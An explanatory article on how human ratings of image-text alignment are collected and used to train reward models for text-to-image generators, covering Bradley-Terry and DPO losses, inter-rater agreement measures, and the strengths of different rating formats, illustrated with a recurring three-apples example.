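# Collecting Human Ratings of Image-Text Alignment, and How Rating Errors Affect Learned Rewards

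## What raters judge, what their answers train, and how agreement is measured

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most well-known ones are diffusion models. To train one, developers gradually add noise to ordinary images until only noise is left, and teach the model to reverse the process. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, with the prompt as an extra input at every step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a coarse-to-fine process, in which structure and detail become more coherent as the noise is removed.

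This training makes a model good at producing pictures that resemble the ones it learned from, but it does not guarantee that they show what the prompt describes. Developers therefore then have people judge generated images, and use their answers to adjust the model. How well this works depends on the answers. Some are careless, some reflect real differences of opinion, and some contain errors that nearly all raters make.

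### Alignment, fidelity and aesthetics

Suppose a model is given the prompt "three red apples on a blue plate" and returns a lovely picture of two red apples on a blue plate.

Image-text alignment is how closely an image shows what its prompt asks for. Here the objects, colours and arrangement are right, but the number of apples is wrong. Alignment is separate from both fidelity and aesthetic quality. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Otani, Togashi and colleagues, 2023) defines fidelity as how well a generated image looks like a real photo, and the picture does well on that measure. Aesthetic quality differs from fidelity because a watercolour can be beautiful without looking like a photo.

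Raters see all of these qualities at once, so their answers depend a good deal on what they are asked to judge. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, had raters score alignment, fidelity and harmlessness separately before ranking the images by preference. Asking only "which image do you prefer?" lets each rater decide how much each quality matters. A rater can reasonably prefer the two-apple picture to a clumsy one with three apples, but that preference doesn't show which image matches the prompt better.

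Text-to-image models often generate the wrong number of objects. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, wrote 150 prompts asking for one to six of an object, such as "three deer", and generated 50 images for each with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older open model. By majority vote of three raters, 43% of the images matched their prompts. Newer systems still make counting errors. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, found that prompts like "a photo of four stop signs" remained hard even after they fine-tuned the generators.

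### The first pipeline

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected ratings, trained a reward model on them, and used it to fine-tune the image generator, a sequence that most later work follows. They wrote about 2,700 simple prompts about 25 everyday things, each specifying a number, a colour, a background or a combination of these, as in "two green dogs in a city". Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced up to 60 images per prompt. Raters saw three images from the same prompt at a time and marked each "good" or "bad" according to whether it matched the prompt. They could skip cases they found hard.

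The resulting dataset had 27,528 images. Raters marked 70.4% of the images for colour prompts as good and 66.9% of those for background prompts, but only 34.4% of those for counting prompts. Lee and colleagues balanced the dataset between good and bad answers, so these shares are not a clean measure of how often the model failed. But they also concluded that the model struggled with numbers and handled colours and backgrounds reliably.

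Next they trained a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and an image and returns a single score. They built it on CLIP, an existing network that converts text and images into comparable lists of numbers, and added a small network that turned those lists into a score. Training minimised the squared difference between this score and a target of 1 for images marked good or 0 for images marked bad.

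They also trained the reward model to score the true prompt for an image marked good above altered versions of that prompt. For a picture of a red dog, "red dog" should score higher than "green dog". For the apples, the altered prompts might ask for two or four. This training helped with prompts outside the training set. On pairs of images for such prompts, the finished reward model agreed with raters' preferences about 80% of the time, more often than CLIP's similarity score did.

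The last step was to fine-tune the existing generator, which means training it further. It learned from its own images, each weighted by its reward, and from ordinary captioned images like those used in its original training. FID is a standard measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, and lower is better. The original model's FID was 13.97. It rose to 26.59 after fine-tuning on the rated images alone, then fell to 16.76 when the team added unrated generated images and the ordinary captioned ones.

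Nine raters then compared the fine-tuned generator with the original on each of 120 prompts. On alignment, at least seven of the nine preferred the fine-tuned generator in 50% of cases. On fidelity, the original did slightly better, 15% against 10%. Lee and colleagues also saw oversaturated colours and duplicated objects. One of their explanations was that they had asked raters mainly about alignment. This seems right, because the ratings held little information about other qualities of the images, so the reward did little to preserve them.

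### From comparisons to a score

Lee and colleagues collected a verdict on each image. Most later reward models learn from side-by-side comparisons, in which a rater sees two images for one prompt and picks the better. A comparison supplies no target number like 1 or 0, so developers need an assumption that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r_A and r_B are the scores of images A and B for the same prompt, then

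P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two images with equal scores each win half the time. An image whose score is 1 higher than the other's wins 73% of the time, and one whose score is 2 higher wins 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a comparison with winner w and loser l, the quantity to minimise, averaged over the whole dataset, is

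loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

as Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, set out. If the winner already leads by 2, the loss is 0.13. If the two images are level it is 0.69, and if the winner trails by 2 it is 2.13. Pairs in the wrong order therefore drive most of the adjustment, and pairs that are already well separated contribute little.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 10 to the score of every image for a prompt would change nothing, so a Bradley-Terry score can rank two apple pictures without showing whether either is good enough. The size of the gap depends on how the votes split. If 73% of raters choose A, the loss is smallest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's. The formula doesn't distinguish raters who preferred B from raters who clicked it by mistake.

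Raters' choices are also often recorded without their reasons. Two images for one prompt usually differ in style, flaws and content, and Su and colleagues argue that a reward model can therefore predict preferences well from looks alone. They tested this by pairing the same image with a correct caption and a wrong one. On one counting test, three widely used reward models (ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2) gave the correct caption the higher score only 53 to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models did better on a second counting test, at 63 to 80%, but these are still poor results for models whose scores are supposed to reflect whether an image shows the requested number of objects.

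Much larger datasets do not obviously fix this. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley-Terry reward on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images without knowing which model made them. They report that the votes capture broad appeal, but the reward largely fails to measure details such as whether every requested object is present. To address this, they add a separate score, the share of "yes" answers to a checklist of questions about the prompt.

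### How ratings reach the generator

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, which leaves the generator unchanged. The generator makes n images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Lee and colleagues tried a version that keeps the best 4 of 16 images. At least seven of nine raters preferred these to 4 random ones on alignment in 46% of cases, with no loss of fidelity. Compared with images from the fine-tuned generator, the selected images were preferred less often on alignment (10% of cases versus 20%) but much more often on fidelity (20% versus 3%). Selection takes more computation, since the generator has to make extra images for every prompt. It also can't help when none of the images matches the prompt, for example when the prompt asks for three apples and no image shows three.

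Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. The generator makes images, the reward model scores them, and training makes the denoising steps that led to high scores more likely. The usual aim is to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the original generator)

where the distance is a statistical one, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and a larger β keeps the generator closer to its starting point. Because the method needs nothing from the reward except its scores, any program that returns a number will do. It can be slow and unstable, however.

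Most reward models are neural networks, so one can calculate the gradient of the score, which is how a small change in an image would change it. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, pass this gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters, so each image gives a direction for improvement as well as a score. ReFL, the method that Xu and colleagues published with ImageReward, had already done something similar with a one-step estimate of the finished image. When maximising an automatic score for beauty, Clark and colleagues' approach was more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning method, and following the gradient through only the last denoising step improved the score most for a given amount of computation. Their generators eventually produced nearly identical high-scoring images, a case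 of over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while people judge the images to be getting worse.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It trains the generator on pairs of preferred and rejected images, raising the probability of the preferred image and lowering that of the rejected one, both measured against a frozen copy of the original generator. The loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss above, with the score replaced by

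β × log(probability under the new generator / probability under the original)

The probability of a finished image is impractical to compute for a diffusion model. Liu and colleagues explain that the diffusion version of DPO avoids this problem by making the comparison at individual denoising steps. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 used this version. *Lens* (2026), a paper on training image generators efficiently, describes such methods as relatively simple and stable compared with reinforcement learning. With DPO, swapping the winner and loser in a comparison directly pushes the generator towards the worse image.

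### Mistakes, disagreements and shared biases

Researchers often use the word "noise" for everything that makes ratings inconsistent. Su and colleagues, for instance, mention noise from disagreement together with noise from labelling errors, and cite 73% agreement between raters. A figure like that can have quite different causes.

Some disagreement between raters comes from random mistakes. One rater might answer "match" for the two-apple picture without counting the apples, and another might mean to answer "no match" but hit the wrong key. Both are label errors, meaning that the recorded judgement differs from the one the rater would give after careful, informed thought. Random mistakes do not consistently favor one answer, so adding raters helps. If each rater independently has a 20% chance of error, the majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and the majority of nine about 2%.

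Genuine disagreement looks the same in the data as label errors. Suppose a picture shows two whole apples and a sliver of a third behind them, or a third apple that is mostly green. One careful rater calls it a match, another does not, and neither would change their mind on reflection. People also want different things from an image. Someone illustrating a counting book will reject a picture with two apples, while someone who wants a kitchen poster may prefer it to an ugly picture with the right number. None of these answers is a label error. Asking more people gives a better estimate of how opinion divides, but does not remove the disagreement. Liu and colleagues list diverse and often conflicting preferences among the field's key challenges, and point to work that learns a distribution over preferences instead of assuming a single one.

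A shared bias is an error that most raters make in the same direction. If the pretty light in the two-apple picture distracts raters so much that each has a 60% chance of not noticing the missing apple, the majority of three raters will be wrong 65% of the time and the majority of nine 73%. With several hundred raters, the majority is almost certain to be wrong, even though each additional rating makes its label look more secure.

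### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Researchers usually check ratings by having two or more people judge the same images and comparing their answers. Percentage agreement, the share of images on which two raters give the same answer, is simple to compute but easily misread, because two people would agree some of the time even without looking at the images.

Suppose two raters judge 100 images. Each says "match" for 80 of them, and they agree on 74:

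| | Rater B: match | Rater B: no match | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: match | 67 | 13 | 80 |
| Rater A: no match | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

That sounds respectable. But if both had handed out their answers at random in the same proportions, they would both have said "match" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the images and both "no match" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. Chance alone gives 68%. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room the raters filled:

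kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.19

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In the table, the raters agree poorly on which images to reject. Rater B rejected only 7 of the 20 images that rater A rejected, and chance would have produced 4. This matters because finding the pictures with missing apples depends on those rejections.

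The same 74% agreement would give a much higher kappa, 0.48, if each rater had said "match" for half of the images, because chance agreement would then be 50%. A percentage like the 73% above is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often raters gave each answer.

Cohen's kappa handles two raters who sort images into categories. Rating projects often have many raters, each of whom sees only some of the images, and they often use scales. Krippendorff's alpha covers these cases by counting disagreement instead of agreement:

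alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the example, the raters disagree on 26% of images and would disagree on about 32% by chance, so alpha is also 0.19. On a 1-to-5 scale, alpha can weight disagreements by how far apart the answers are. With squared distances, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts as 1, and one between 1 and 5 counts as 16. Alpha falls below zero when raters disagree more than chance would predict. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8, draw only tentative conclusions when alpha is between about 0.67 and 0.8, and discard data with a lower alpha.

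By that convention, much of the rating data on generated images would be discarded, though for a long time nobody could have known. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on text-to-image generation and found that 20 included human evaluation, none of which reported a measure of agreement. When they collected their own ratings on five-point scales, alpha for alignment was 0.48 on captions of ordinary photographs and 0.19 on DrawBench, a set of deliberately difficult prompts with long texts, rare words and misspellings. They suggest that the DrawBench prompts were harder to judge. That is plausible, but raters' slips and different readings of a strange prompt both lower alpha, so it cannot be used to tell them apart.

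High agreement would not show that the raters were right, either. Two raters who answer "match" whenever an image is attractive, without counting anything, will agree almost every time on a mixture of pretty and ugly pictures. Kappa and alpha will be close to 1, yet both raters will mislabel the two apples. A shared bias like this raises the agreement statistics. A researcher can check the apple labels independently by counting the fruit, but there is nothing to count for a prompt such as "a peaceful kitchen".

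## Choosing the question and the answer format

Suppose the generator makes a second picture for "three red apples on a blue plate". This one has all three apples, but its flat light and dull background make it less attractive than the first, which has only two. A developer can ask raters about these pictures in several ways, and the answers contain quite different information.

| Format | Question | Likely answer for the two-apple picture | What the answer leaves out |
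|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Does the image show everything in the prompt? | No | Which detail is wrong, and how much is right |
| 1-to-5 scale | How well does the image match the prompt? | 3 or 4 | Which detail is wrong, and how strict the rater is |
| Word marks | Which words does the image fail to match? | "three", perhaps also "apples" | How much each word matters |
| Checklist | Are there apples? Are there three? Are they red? Is there a plate? Is it blue? Are the apples on it? | Five times yes, once no | Anything the list does not ask about |
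| Side by side | Which image matches the prompt better? | The plainer picture wins | Why it won, and whether either picture is good enough |

A program can sometimes replace the rater. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested image generators on scenes of coloured shapes, which a program can check exactly, in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts*. The best model, GPT-Image-2.5, got only 21% of the hardest set right. No such program exists for photographs of apples, so developers mostly rely on people.

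### How each format goes wrong

A yes/no question works well when it is exact. In *What You See is What You Read?*, Yarom, Bitton and colleagues (2023) asked three crowdworkers whether the image presented all the details in the text correctly. Anyone who answered "no" also had to describe the main mismatch. All three agreed on 80% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.72. Some of these pairs were probably easy, because a language model had rewritten the caption to contradict the image, for example by changing a knife to a spoon. The format's main weakness is that a "no" doesn't show how large the mismatch is, so the two-apple picture gets the same label as a picture of a bicycle. The written descriptions supply some of this information, but someone has to read them to get it.

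*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a large study at Google, used the other four formats on the same images and gave examples of how the first three fail.

On the 1-to-5 scale, raters who see the same flaw can give different scores. For the prompt "The raccoon holds the cat", three raters all noticed that the image was imperfect but scored it 2, 3 and 4. Raters can also be influenced by qualities other than alignment. One of three raters took a point off a picture of a giraffe that matched its prompt perfectly, apparently because it was black and white. So a 4 for the two-apple picture might mean "one small mistake" from one rater and "wrong, but pretty" from another.

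Word marks show where the problem is, but raters do not always agree on which words to mark. For a prompt with the phrase "more shirts than pizzas", raters seemed to agree that the quantity was wrong but marked different words. The same could easily happen with the apples. If the score is the share of words that match, a rater who marks only "three" gives the picture 6 out of 7, or 0.86, while a rater who marks "three" and "apples" gives it 5 out of 7, or 0.71. The score also depends on the prompt's length. In a 50-word prompt, marking only "three" would lower the score by just 2%, however important the number was to the person who wrote the prompt.

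A checklist's results depend heavily on who writes the questions. In the Gecko study, a language model wrote them from the prompt. For "A church without a steeple" it produced both "Does the church have a steeple?" and "Is the steeple missing?", so no image could earn a "yes" to both. For "A wood carving of an owl", the questions were whether there was an owl, whether there was a wood carving, and whether the carving was made of wood. An image of a live owl next to a wooden carving of a duck would get a "yes" to all three. If the list for the apples omitted the number, raters would agree perfectly in giving the two-apple picture full marks.

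In a side-by-side comparison, the plainer picture should win if raters answer the question about the prompt instead of choosing the picture they like. The result records only which picture won, not how many apples it showed. If the rival had shown four apples, both pictures would have been wrong, and one of them could still have won. Otani and colleagues point out that an image can win because it is good or because the baseline is weak.

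### The wording of the question

Raters also need to know what the points on a scale mean. In a small pilot with 200 caption-image pairs, Otani and colleagues compared two versions of a rating task. Half the images came from Stable Diffusion, and half were the real photographs that the captions described. One version used the typical wording of a five-point scale, and the other used more specific questions and labels. In the more specific version, the alignment labels described more precisely how much of the caption the image matched. For fidelity, raters judged whether the image looked AI-generated or real instead of rating its general quality.

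Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.26 for alignment and from 0.18 to 0.39 for fidelity. This is a large gain for a change that costs almost nothing. But 0.26 is still far below the usual minimum of 0.67, and Otani and colleagues needed stricter screening of raters to raise agreement further.

The two gains may also have different causes. In the alignment task the question stayed roughly the same and the labels became clearer, while in the fidelity task the question changed, since "is this a good picture?" and "is this a real photograph?" can have different answers. Part of the improvement in fidelity ratings may come from asking a narrower question. This is often sensible, as long as the narrower question is the one the developer cares about.

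Otani and colleagues warn in particular against labelling only the two ends of a scale, which leaves each rater to decide what the points in between mean. In the apple example, raters would know where to put the two-apple picture if one point were labelled "one detail is wrong".

### The Gecko study

Gecko was designed to compare answer formats, prompts and automatic metrics. Wiles and colleagues resampled half of its 2,000 prompts from existing collections, which include long and messy descriptions. They built the other half skill by skill, mostly with a language model, to cover skills such as counting, colour, spatial relations and written text in a controlled way. Four generators made an image for each prompt: Google's Imagen and Muse, and two versions of Stable Diffusion, SDXL and 1.5. Forty raters then gave about 108,000 answers, three for each image or pair of images in each format.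 The work took 2,675 hours, or about 90 seconds per answer. Marking words took about 30 seconds longer than using the scale.

The table gives alpha for each format, with ranges in brackets. Alpha is averaged over the four generators, or over the six pairs of generators for side-by-side comparisons.

| Format | Prompts from existing collections | Prompts written by skill |
|---|---|---|
| Word marks | 0.76 (0.66–0.82) | 0.69 (0.67–0.72) |
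| Checklist | 0.66 (0.57–0.72) | 0.73 (0.70–0.75) |
| 1-to-5 scale | 0.64 (0.36–0.78) | 0.58 (0.56–0.59) |
| Side by side | 0.45 (0.39–0.54) | 0.55 (0.49–0.60) |

Word marks and checklists, which ask for several small judgements per image, did best overall. The scale was inconsistent on the existing prompts, with an alpha of 0.78 for Muse but 0.36 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Side-by-side comparison did worst, with an alpha below 0.5 for 6 of the 12 combinations of generator pair and prompt set. Five of those six were on the existing prompts. If we exclude "unsure" answers and assume that each side wins about half the time, an alpha of 0.45 means that two raters agree on roughly 73% of pairs, the same agreement rate that Su and colleagues cite for preference data.

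The format also changed which generator came out ahead. Wiles and colleagues counted one generator as better than another only if a statistical test gave p < 0.001. On the prompts from existing collections, Imagen lost to the other three generators by word marks but beat all three in side-by-side comparison. On the scale, it tied with Muse and lost to the two Stable Diffusion models. On the checklist, it tied with Muse and SDXL and beat Stable Diffusion 1.5. The formats mostly agreed on the prompts written to test specific skills, and they also conflicted less on a subset of prompts that raters judged more consistently.

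The cause of the reversal is unclear, but the "unsure" button may have contributed. When raters marked words on the existing prompts, they chose "unsure" for 44% of ratings for Imagen, 41% for Muse, 20% for SDXL and 13% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Because these rates differ so much, the rule for turning an unsure word into a number could easily affect the ranking.

Formats that agree on which generator is better can still disagree about individual images. Even on the more reliable prompts, the scores from word marks, the scale and the checklist each predicted the side-by-side winner only 71 to 72% of the time. Some of the misses must come from errors in the side-by-side answers, which had the lowest agreement. Because reward models train on individual images and pairs, two developers who collected ratings of the same images in different formats would train their models on noticeably different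 ratings.

The answer format also affects which automatic metric performs better. TIFA is a metric in which one model generates questions about the image and another answers them. On the existing prompts, it tracked raters' scale scores better than PyramidCLIP, a relative of CLIP (a rank correlation of 0.34 against 0.27). But PyramidCLIP correctly picked the side-by-side winner 64% of the time, compared with 42% for TIFA.

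### Experts who agreed more when comparing

The low agreement on comparisons is surprising, since many researchers prefer them for their consistency. Saying which of two things is better is usually easier than scoring one of them, and raters don't need to share a scale. A recent study of experts supports this view. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 specialists in Chinese painting judge 150 paintings in both formats, with five specialists and 50 paintings in each of three categories. They judged brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality.

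The experts first scored every painting from 1 to 5 and could look at reference paintings for each level. After a two-day break, they compared pairs of the same paintings, choosing A, B or a tie. Each expert judged 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in their category. This gave 3,750 scores and 45,900 comparisons in total.

Zhao and colleagues turned each expert's answers into a ranking and used Kendall's W to measure how similar the rankings were, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Agreement was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. The design is strong because the same people judged the same paintings both ways.

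Comparisons were the least reliable format in one careful study but the more reliable of two formats in another. At least four differences between the studies could explain this.

The advantage of comparisons may depend on the attribute being judged. Raters in the Gecko study judged alignment, which often breaks down into facts that they can check one at a time. The painting experts judged beauty and skill. Artistic conception has no checklist, and one expert may give a 3 where another gives a 4. Within the painting study, comparisons had the largest advantage for overall quality and artistic conception and the smallest for colour, which fits this explanation.

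This can't be the full explanation, though, because comparisons sometimes work better for alignment too. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people how well captions matched images. When the researchers converted each person's 1-to-5 scores into choices between pairs, average kappa was 0.69. Direct comparisons gave 0.85 when the two items were far apart in quality and 0.78 when they were closer. The study was very small, with ten questions per task. All the disagreement on the far-apart pairs came from one person, who differed from the other seven on two questions.

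**The closeness of the images.** The items that Minni and colleagues used for their easier comparisons differed by 2.57 points on average on a five-point scale, and those in the harder set by 1.16. The effect of such gaps can be calculated. Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, every pair has the same gap in score, and p is the chance that a rater picks the better image. Two raters then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If the left and right images win equally often, chance agreement is 0.5, and in a large sample

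alpha = (2p − 1)²

With a gap of 3 between the scores, p is 0.95 and alpha is 0.82. Alpha falls to 0.58 with a gap of 2 and to 0.21 with a gap of 1, even though the raters are equally careful, because the images are more alike. In Gecko, each pair showed two generators' attempts at the same prompt, which would often have been about equally good. The paintings came from three deliberately chosen quality levels, so many of those pairs were probably easier to judge.

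Individual experts called a tie between 0% and 26% of the time. If one expert calls a tie and another narrowly prefers A, they may almost agree, but an agreement statistic that treats the answers as separate categories counts this as a full disagreement. Alpha for a 1-to-5 scale can penalize small differences less.

The choice of statistic is probably the most important difference. Kendall's W compares whole rankings. Each painting appeared in about 24 of an expert's comparisons for each quality, so random slips could cancel out before anyone measured agreement. Alpha for comparisons measures agreement on one pair at a time. Zhao and colleagues also calculated alpha and found a value of 0.37, lower than any of the 12 values in the Gecko study. By this measure, the painting experts agreed with each other less on a typical comparison than Gecko's crowdworkers did.

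When Zhao and colleagues converted the experts' scores into choices on the same pairs, alpha for the scores was 0.31. This is the fairest test of the two formats in either study because it puts both kinds of answer into the same form, and agreement was still slightly higher for comparisons. The Gecko table instead compares agreement on single images with agreement on pairs. The single images range from excellent to very poor, which makes agreement on them look better. Converting Gecko's 1-to-5 scores into choices between images for the same prompt might well lower their alpha too.

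The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Agreement on individual comparisons was modest in both. For judgements of taste, comparisons seem to work slightly better than scores, and collecting many comparisons per image gives a stable ranking. For alignment, the evidence favours breaking the prompt into small questions, but it is uncertain whether a scale works better than a side-by-side comparison.

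### Ties and "unsure"

Many image pairs have no clear winner. A rater who must choose between two equally good images has to guess, and the dataset records the guess as a preference. In *TIT-Score* (2025), a paper on very long prompts, 15 trained raters could choose the left image, the right image or a tie, because forcing a choice between comparable images would have made the data less accurate.

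The standard Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, so developers often drop them. This discards useful information, since a tie is evidence that two scores should be close. *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on video generation, reports that a reward model with the standard loss often gives tied pairs sizeable score gaps, while a version that includes ties keeps the gaps near zero. Zhao and colleagues used another such version, published by Roger Davidson in 1970. If images A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

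P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab)), where a = e^(r_A) and b = e^(r_B)

The number ν describes how readily raters call a tie. The probabilities of a win for A and a win for B have the same denominator, with a and b as the numerators. If ν is 1 and the scores are equal, each of the three outcomes has a probability of one third. If A's score is instead 2 higher than B's, A wins 67% of the time, B wins 9% of the time, and 24% of the answers are ties. Ties are most likely when the scores are equal, so each tie pulls the two scores together during training.

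Scales can also produce near-ties, because people rarely give exactly the same score to two pictures they like equally, at least on a fine scale. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) describes such small differences as often random noise. When the paper excluded pairs whose scores differed by less than a threshold, the models it tested predicted people's preferences more accurately. Some improvement was inevitable because the remaining pairs were easier, but the result is still a good reason not to treat a score of 71 against 70 as a preference.

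A tie can also hide a real difference. If raters judge overall quality, the lovely picture with two apples might tie with the plain picture with three. *EditReward* (2025) describes the same problem in image editing, where one edited image may follow the instruction better and the other may look better. It turns each such tie into two training examples with opposite winners, one for each strength. To get a score for alignment alone, it would be simpler to ask raters only about alignment.

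"Unsure" is a different answer from a tie, although developers sometimes use one button for both. In Gecko's side-by-side task, raters could choose only left, right or "unsure". A rater could choose "unsure" because both images matched the prompt, because neither did, or because the prompt made no sense. Separate buttons for "both match", "neither matches" and "can't tell" would distinguish these cases. The first two would also recover some information about whether each image matches the prompt, which a choice between left and right doesn't record.

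Raters are often unsure because they lack some piece of knowledge. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) asked six professional raters yes/no questions about landmarks, artistic styles and named characters or products. The raters answered "unsure" 63% of the time. When they saw three reference images next to the generated one, that share fell to 2.5% and alpha rose from 0.47 to 0.57. Alpha rose further, to 0.64, when raters could grade the similarity instead of answering yes or no. Without the "unsure" button, the raters would have had to guess on most of these questions, and the researchers might never have learned that reference images would help.

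### What comparisons cannot show

Most researchers have used comparisons. Of the 20 papers with human evaluation that Otani and colleagues surveyed, ten had raters pick the best of several images, nine had them rank images, and only three used a rating scale. Otani and colleagues chose a scale for their own work, though they accepted that scales are harder for raters and give noisier answers. Their main reason was that a comparison needs a baseline. Generators improve so quickly that a baseline soon becomes outdated, and a 70% win rate against last year's model isn't comparable to the same rate against this year's.

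The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly as generators are added. Four generators form 6 pairs, but 20 form 190. With a rating scale, each new generator adds only its own images to rate.

Scores can also rank two generators correctly on every prompt but wrongly on average. Wiles and colleagues give an example with three prompts. Generator A is much better than generator B on the first prompt and very slightly worse on the other two, so A is better overall. An automatic metric gives A 0.1 on every prompt and gives B 0.05, 0.8 and 0.8. These scores rank the generators correctly on all three prompts, but B's average is 0.55 and A's is 0.1. A reward model that learns only from comparisons within a prompt can have this fault, because its training doesn't fix the level of its scores from one prompt to the next.

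A modest number of ratings can supply the level that comparisons lack. Zhao and colleagues selected three to six paintings in each group whose 1-to-5 scores the experts agreed on, and used them as fixed points when deriving scores from comparisons with two statistical methods. The two methods' final scores differed by an average of 0.16 on the five-point scale with the fixed points, and by 0.28 without them. The ratings added relatively little to the experts' work, taking about 7 hours in total, while the comparisons took 108.

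### Matching the format to the purpose

If a reward model is meant to score whether a picture has three apples, it is best to ask raters exactly that. Eldesokey and colleagues recommend yes/no questions for counts, colours, positions and other facts, and give "Are there three apples?" as an example. A list of such questions gives a score with some gradation and shows which requirement failed. Someone should check the list before raters see it, particularly when the prompt contains a negation.

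Yes/no answers are less suitable when an image can be partly right. If a sign has one misspelt word, for example, raters who must answer yes or no will disagree. For written text in images, Eldesokey and colleagues found an alpha of 0.63 with a single yes/no question, 0.81 with a five-point scale and 0.89 when raters checked each word. Marks on words or image regions also suit developers who want to know where a generator fails, and several larger datasets now include them.

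A rating scale is useful for tracking progress over time or setting a minimum standard, as long as every point has a clear label. It is a poor choice for judging overall how well an image matches a complicated prompt, because one number has to cover every part of the prompt.

Side-by-side comparison suits questions of taste, such as which picture is more attractive, and decisions between two specific generators. It also produces the pairs that Bradley-Terry rewards and DPO need, but developers can often make these pairs from other formats. If raters answer "no" for the two-apple picture and "yes" for the plain one, their answers provide both a winner and the reason it won. Developers cannot recover those two answers from knowing only that the plain picture won.

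When the budget allows little checking, Wiles and colleagues advise testing automatic metrics against at least one absolute format and one comparison. It also makes sense to try both formats before collecting ratings at scale. A developer can have raters judge one small set of images in both formats and look at where the results conflict. If an attractive picture wins the comparison but fails the checklist, the raters in the comparison were probably judging its beauty, and the developer should rewrite the question before paying for 100,000 answers.

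## Asking about words, regions and separate criteria

A single answer about a whole image doesn't show why the rater gave it. If the prompt asks for three apples and a rater picks an attractive image with two over a plain one with three, the developer can't tell whether the rater miscounted or just liked the lighting. A reward model trained on such answers has to infer the reasons from many examples, and it can easily infer the wrong ones.

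Some developers therefore ask raters which words the image fails to show, which part of the image is wrong, or how well the image meets several separate criteria. In the Gecko study, raters agreed with each other more when they marked words or answered a checklist than when they gave one score. But higher agreement doesn't guarantee a better reward model, and the evidence is mixed on whether these methods produce one.

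### Marks on words and regions

*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He et al., 2024) describes RichHF-18K, the best-known dataset of this kind. Three raters judged each of its 18,000 images, which come from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of prompts and generated images. The raters clicked on places that looked implausible, such as a hand with six fingers, and on places that did not match the prompt. They also marked the words in the prompt that the image did not show, and scored the image out of five for plausibility, alignment, aesthetics and overall quality.

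Liang and colleagues averaged the three raters' scores and took a majority vote on each word. They turned each click into a disc with a radius of a twentieth of the image's height, then averaged the three raters' discs into a heatmap. If one rater marks "three" for the two-apple picture, another marks "three" and "apples", and the third marks nothing, the majority vote keeps "three" and drops "apples". A stray click from one rater stays in the heatmap at a third of full strength.

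The team then trained a model to predict the heatmaps, the marked words and the four scores for new images, and used it to improve Muse, one of Google's image generators. Muse made several images per prompt, and the team fine-tuned it on those with the highest predicted plausibility. On new prompts, raters preferred the fine-tuned version about half the time and the original about a sixth of the time. The team also used the predicted heatmaps to select which part of an image Muse should redraw while leaving the rest alone. The fine-tuning gain came from an ordinary single score for plausibility, so it doesn't show that marking regions or words produces a better reward for alignment.

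When something is missing from an image, raters have no obvious region to mark. If the prompt asks for three apples and the image shows two on a plate, a rater might click on the gap where the third could have gone, on the two apples, or on the whole plate. *ImageDoctor* (2025), which trained a model on RichHF-18K, notes that raters may disagree about which regions are misaligned, and that this makes the training data noisy.

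In *Where, What, Why, and Importance*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) criticise heatmaps made from clicks for a different reason, because the marked area depends on the size of the disc drawn around each click, not the size of the fault, and nothing links a fault to an explanation. Their 112 raters instead drew a box around each fault in about 30,000 images from four recent generators, labelled it as an artifact or a mismatch with the prompt, and wrote a short description. About 39% of the images had at least one mismatch. A fine-tuning method can then penalise the faulty parts of an image more than the rest by lowering the reward only inside the boxes.

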